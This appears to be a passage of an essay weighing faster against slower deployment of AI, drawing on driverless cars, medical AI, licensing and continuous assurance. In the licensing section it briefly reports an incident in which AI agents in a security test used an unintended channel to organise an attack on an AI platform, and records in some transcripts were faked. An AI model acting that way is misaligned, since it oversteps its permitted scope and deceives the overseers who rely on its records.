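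Gans (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* by changing one assumption. If people can discover AI's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it afterwards. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, his examples include misinformation and disruption to education, which are hard to study in a laboratory.

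A school can usually drop a program that turns out badly, but a disaster may be the first sign that a reactor's protection system is faulty. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argues for small-scale experiments, rather than unlimited release, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Running the press camera alongside the mat would be such an experiment.

### The case for waiting

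Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, wants rigorous tests before anyone deploys a high-risk AI system. He told The Straits Times in September 2026 that aviation learned through accidents, and that AI developers should not wait for a catastrophe before they build safeguards (*AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*). This argument is strongest where the harm is irreversible and an early accident could kill hundreds of people.

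Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that even the most capable learned models are too unreliable for unsupervised work in which a failure would hurt someone. He cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who observed that military researchers developed drones for 30 years, whereas companies sold generative AI without a comparable period of testing to find its limits. Carchidi says organisations that adopt the models therefore have to rearrange their work around weaknesses they poorly understand. He wants public funding for systems that combine learning with explicit rules, so for him waiting means redesigning the technology as well as writing standards.

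Copies of the same software can also fail together. If 1,000 drivers each break down one day in 1,000, independently, a city can expect about one stopped car a day. If 1,000 identical cars all stop for the same reason, the city may have no trouble for years and then 1,000 stopped cars in one afternoon. The average is the same, but ambulances can get round one stopped car and may not get round 1,000. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stopped when a nearby concert overloaded the mobile-phone network, and they ask what would happen after an earthquake. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and, as Carchidi notes, some Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

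Identical software has the advantage that a company can correct every car with one update, but someone has to find the fault first.

Public trust is another reason to wait. In reply to the claim that any obstacle to automation leads to deaths, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that the public will trust the cars only if they behave acceptably. JURIST's *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology* (2023) blames the industry for losing trust by claiming that its cars were already saving lives when the technology was still immature. But Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* observes that strong safety data on driverless cars have not made people trust them more. A regulator who waits only for better statistics could therefore wait a long time without gaining much public confidence.

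Pedestrians do not agree to take part when a company puts driverless cars on their street. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines cars that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the danger to pedestrians. American drivers killed about 7,500 pedestrians in 2022, so pedestrian deaths would rise by 15,000, to about 22,500 a year. Total road deaths would still fall by nearly half, from about 40,000. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but his example shows that total deaths can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. RAND's count of lives would record that only as an improvement.

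Smaller signs of uneven risk already exist. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and Koopman and Widen note that 11 were near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Nobody could show that delays to emergency crews had harmed a patient. The district also has many emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration.

Koopman would require a self-driving car to meet several conditions, including causing no more harm overall than human drivers, putting no identifiable group at substantial extra risk, and obeying traffic laws. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason for regulators to hold it back for further improvement.

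### The case against waiting

People who want faster release point first to the deaths that occur in the meantime. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who made this case in the New York Times. Researchers stop a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans had died in road crashes the previous year, and the neurosurgeon considered rapid expansion of driverless cars a public-health imperative. (Schneier, a security expert, remarks that the article sounds as if Waymo had paid for it.)

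The comparison with a trial is only partly fair. Researchers who stop a trial early have assigned patients to the treatment at random, and they recommend the drug they tested, not every drug of its type. Waymo's good record comes from roads the company chose, and it is little evidence of how safe a competitor's car is.

Estimates of the lives at stake are also easy to inflate. In 2018, Waymo's chief executive predicted that driverless cars would prevent 1.25 million deaths a year worldwide. *Selling AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) objects that this assumes roads, driving conditions and drivers everywhere are like those in the few countries where most of the cars would operate.

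Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, an American policy institute, extends the argument to medicine. He cites a study in which an eight-week delay in breast-cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17 per cent, and argues that AI which speeds up care will save lives. The study measured the effect of late surgery, so it supports his argument only if AI makes treatment faster without making it worse. Williamson would keep safety rules, but wants the same standards to apply whether or not a product uses AI. He suggests that an automated driver, like a new human driver, could start with a restricted licence.

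His proposal is less neutral than it sounds, because a standard that requires engineers to trace every requirement to a line of code would rule out every neural network.

Koopman and Wagner give a different reason not to wait for conclusive evidence. Developers can reduce the remaining uncertainty only by operating many cars, which they can't justify while so much uncertainty remains. Standards committees face the same difficulty, because they need field experience to know which requirements prevent accidents.

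If a committee writes the rules anyway, it may make a poor method compulsory. A law that required testers to count activated neurons, the measure that Bensalem and colleagues criticised, would have cost companies money and given assessors false confidence. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group, Depp argues that regulators can require yesterday's best practices but not methods that nobody has discovered yet. He adds that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out.

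A standard that lets companies use another method if they can justify it is less likely to cause this problem than a fixed rule, but it gives the assessor more to judge.

### Continuous assurance instead of licences

Depp also argues against licensing itself. A test can reveal faults, but no finite set of tests can show that a system will never behave unacceptably with new users, new tools or the next software update. A licence turns the result of one test into lasting permission. Customers may mistake the licence for a guarantee, and in American law it can protect the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients from suing in state courts over its approved design.

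His main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, used an unintended channel to organise an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The test revealed a failure its designers had not foreseen. But outside investigators found successfully faked records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, and after six days on site they could give only preliminary answers.

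Depp would replace the licence with continuous assurance, in which companies keep gathering evidence for as long as the system is in use. Developers would give agents only the permissions they need, keep records of versions and incidents, repeat tests after important changes, and release systems in stages. Each developer would publish a safety case that customers, auditors and insurers could challenge. Courts would deal with the harm that still occurred, and the government would not decide which general-purpose models could enter the market.

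Depp's first premise is correct, but it doesn't follow that licensing is useless. He accepts that drug trials can't prove a drug safe for every patient either, and that approval manages uncertainty without removing it. A licence requires enough evidence for a stated use, not proof. He also takes his model of continuous checking from drug manufacturing, where American law requires manufacturers to validate their processes and the FDA still decides which drugs may go on sale. That example supports checking both before and after approval. His case for abolishing approval therefore depends on his claims about cost, competition and misplaced confidence, which are harder to establish and will vary between industries.

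Continuous assurance on its own also means that faults are found while the public is exposed to them. In the decision example, monitoring lowers the threshold to 50 per cent, but if the system is unsound, 100 people are injured before anyone withdraws it. A hospital that buys an AI system can demand audits and compensation in its contract, but a pedestrian near a robotaxi or a visitor who walks up to the press has no such contract. They can sue after an accident, but that does little for anyone who is killed.

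Frequent updates make the problem worse. In the December 2025 mailing-list exchange with Jones, Koopman pointed out that each update could invalidate earlier experience. The same objection applies to a licence that covers all later versions.

Koopman and Wagner propose a compromise for cars. Before release, developers do as much testing and simulation as is practical, follow established standards for the conventional parts, and show that they expect the car to be safe enough. The compromise allows more uncertainty at release than traditional safety engineering does. In exchange, developers must investigate every incident and near miss, and must not plan to fix poor quality after release. Koopman and Wagner say that no developer should release a car it suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before correcting it. They leave open who should enforce this, but a regulator could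 make these duties conditions of a licence.

Near misses could also help reveal the risk of rare accidents that monitoring tends to overlook. If a system causes one large accident in ten years but has 100 near misses for each accident, it has about ten near misses a year. The chance of at least one near miss in the first three months is 92 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for an accident. This works only if somebody recognises the near miss. If a Cruise car had bumped a person who got clear before it pulled over, the car would have appeared to be doing what its designers intended.
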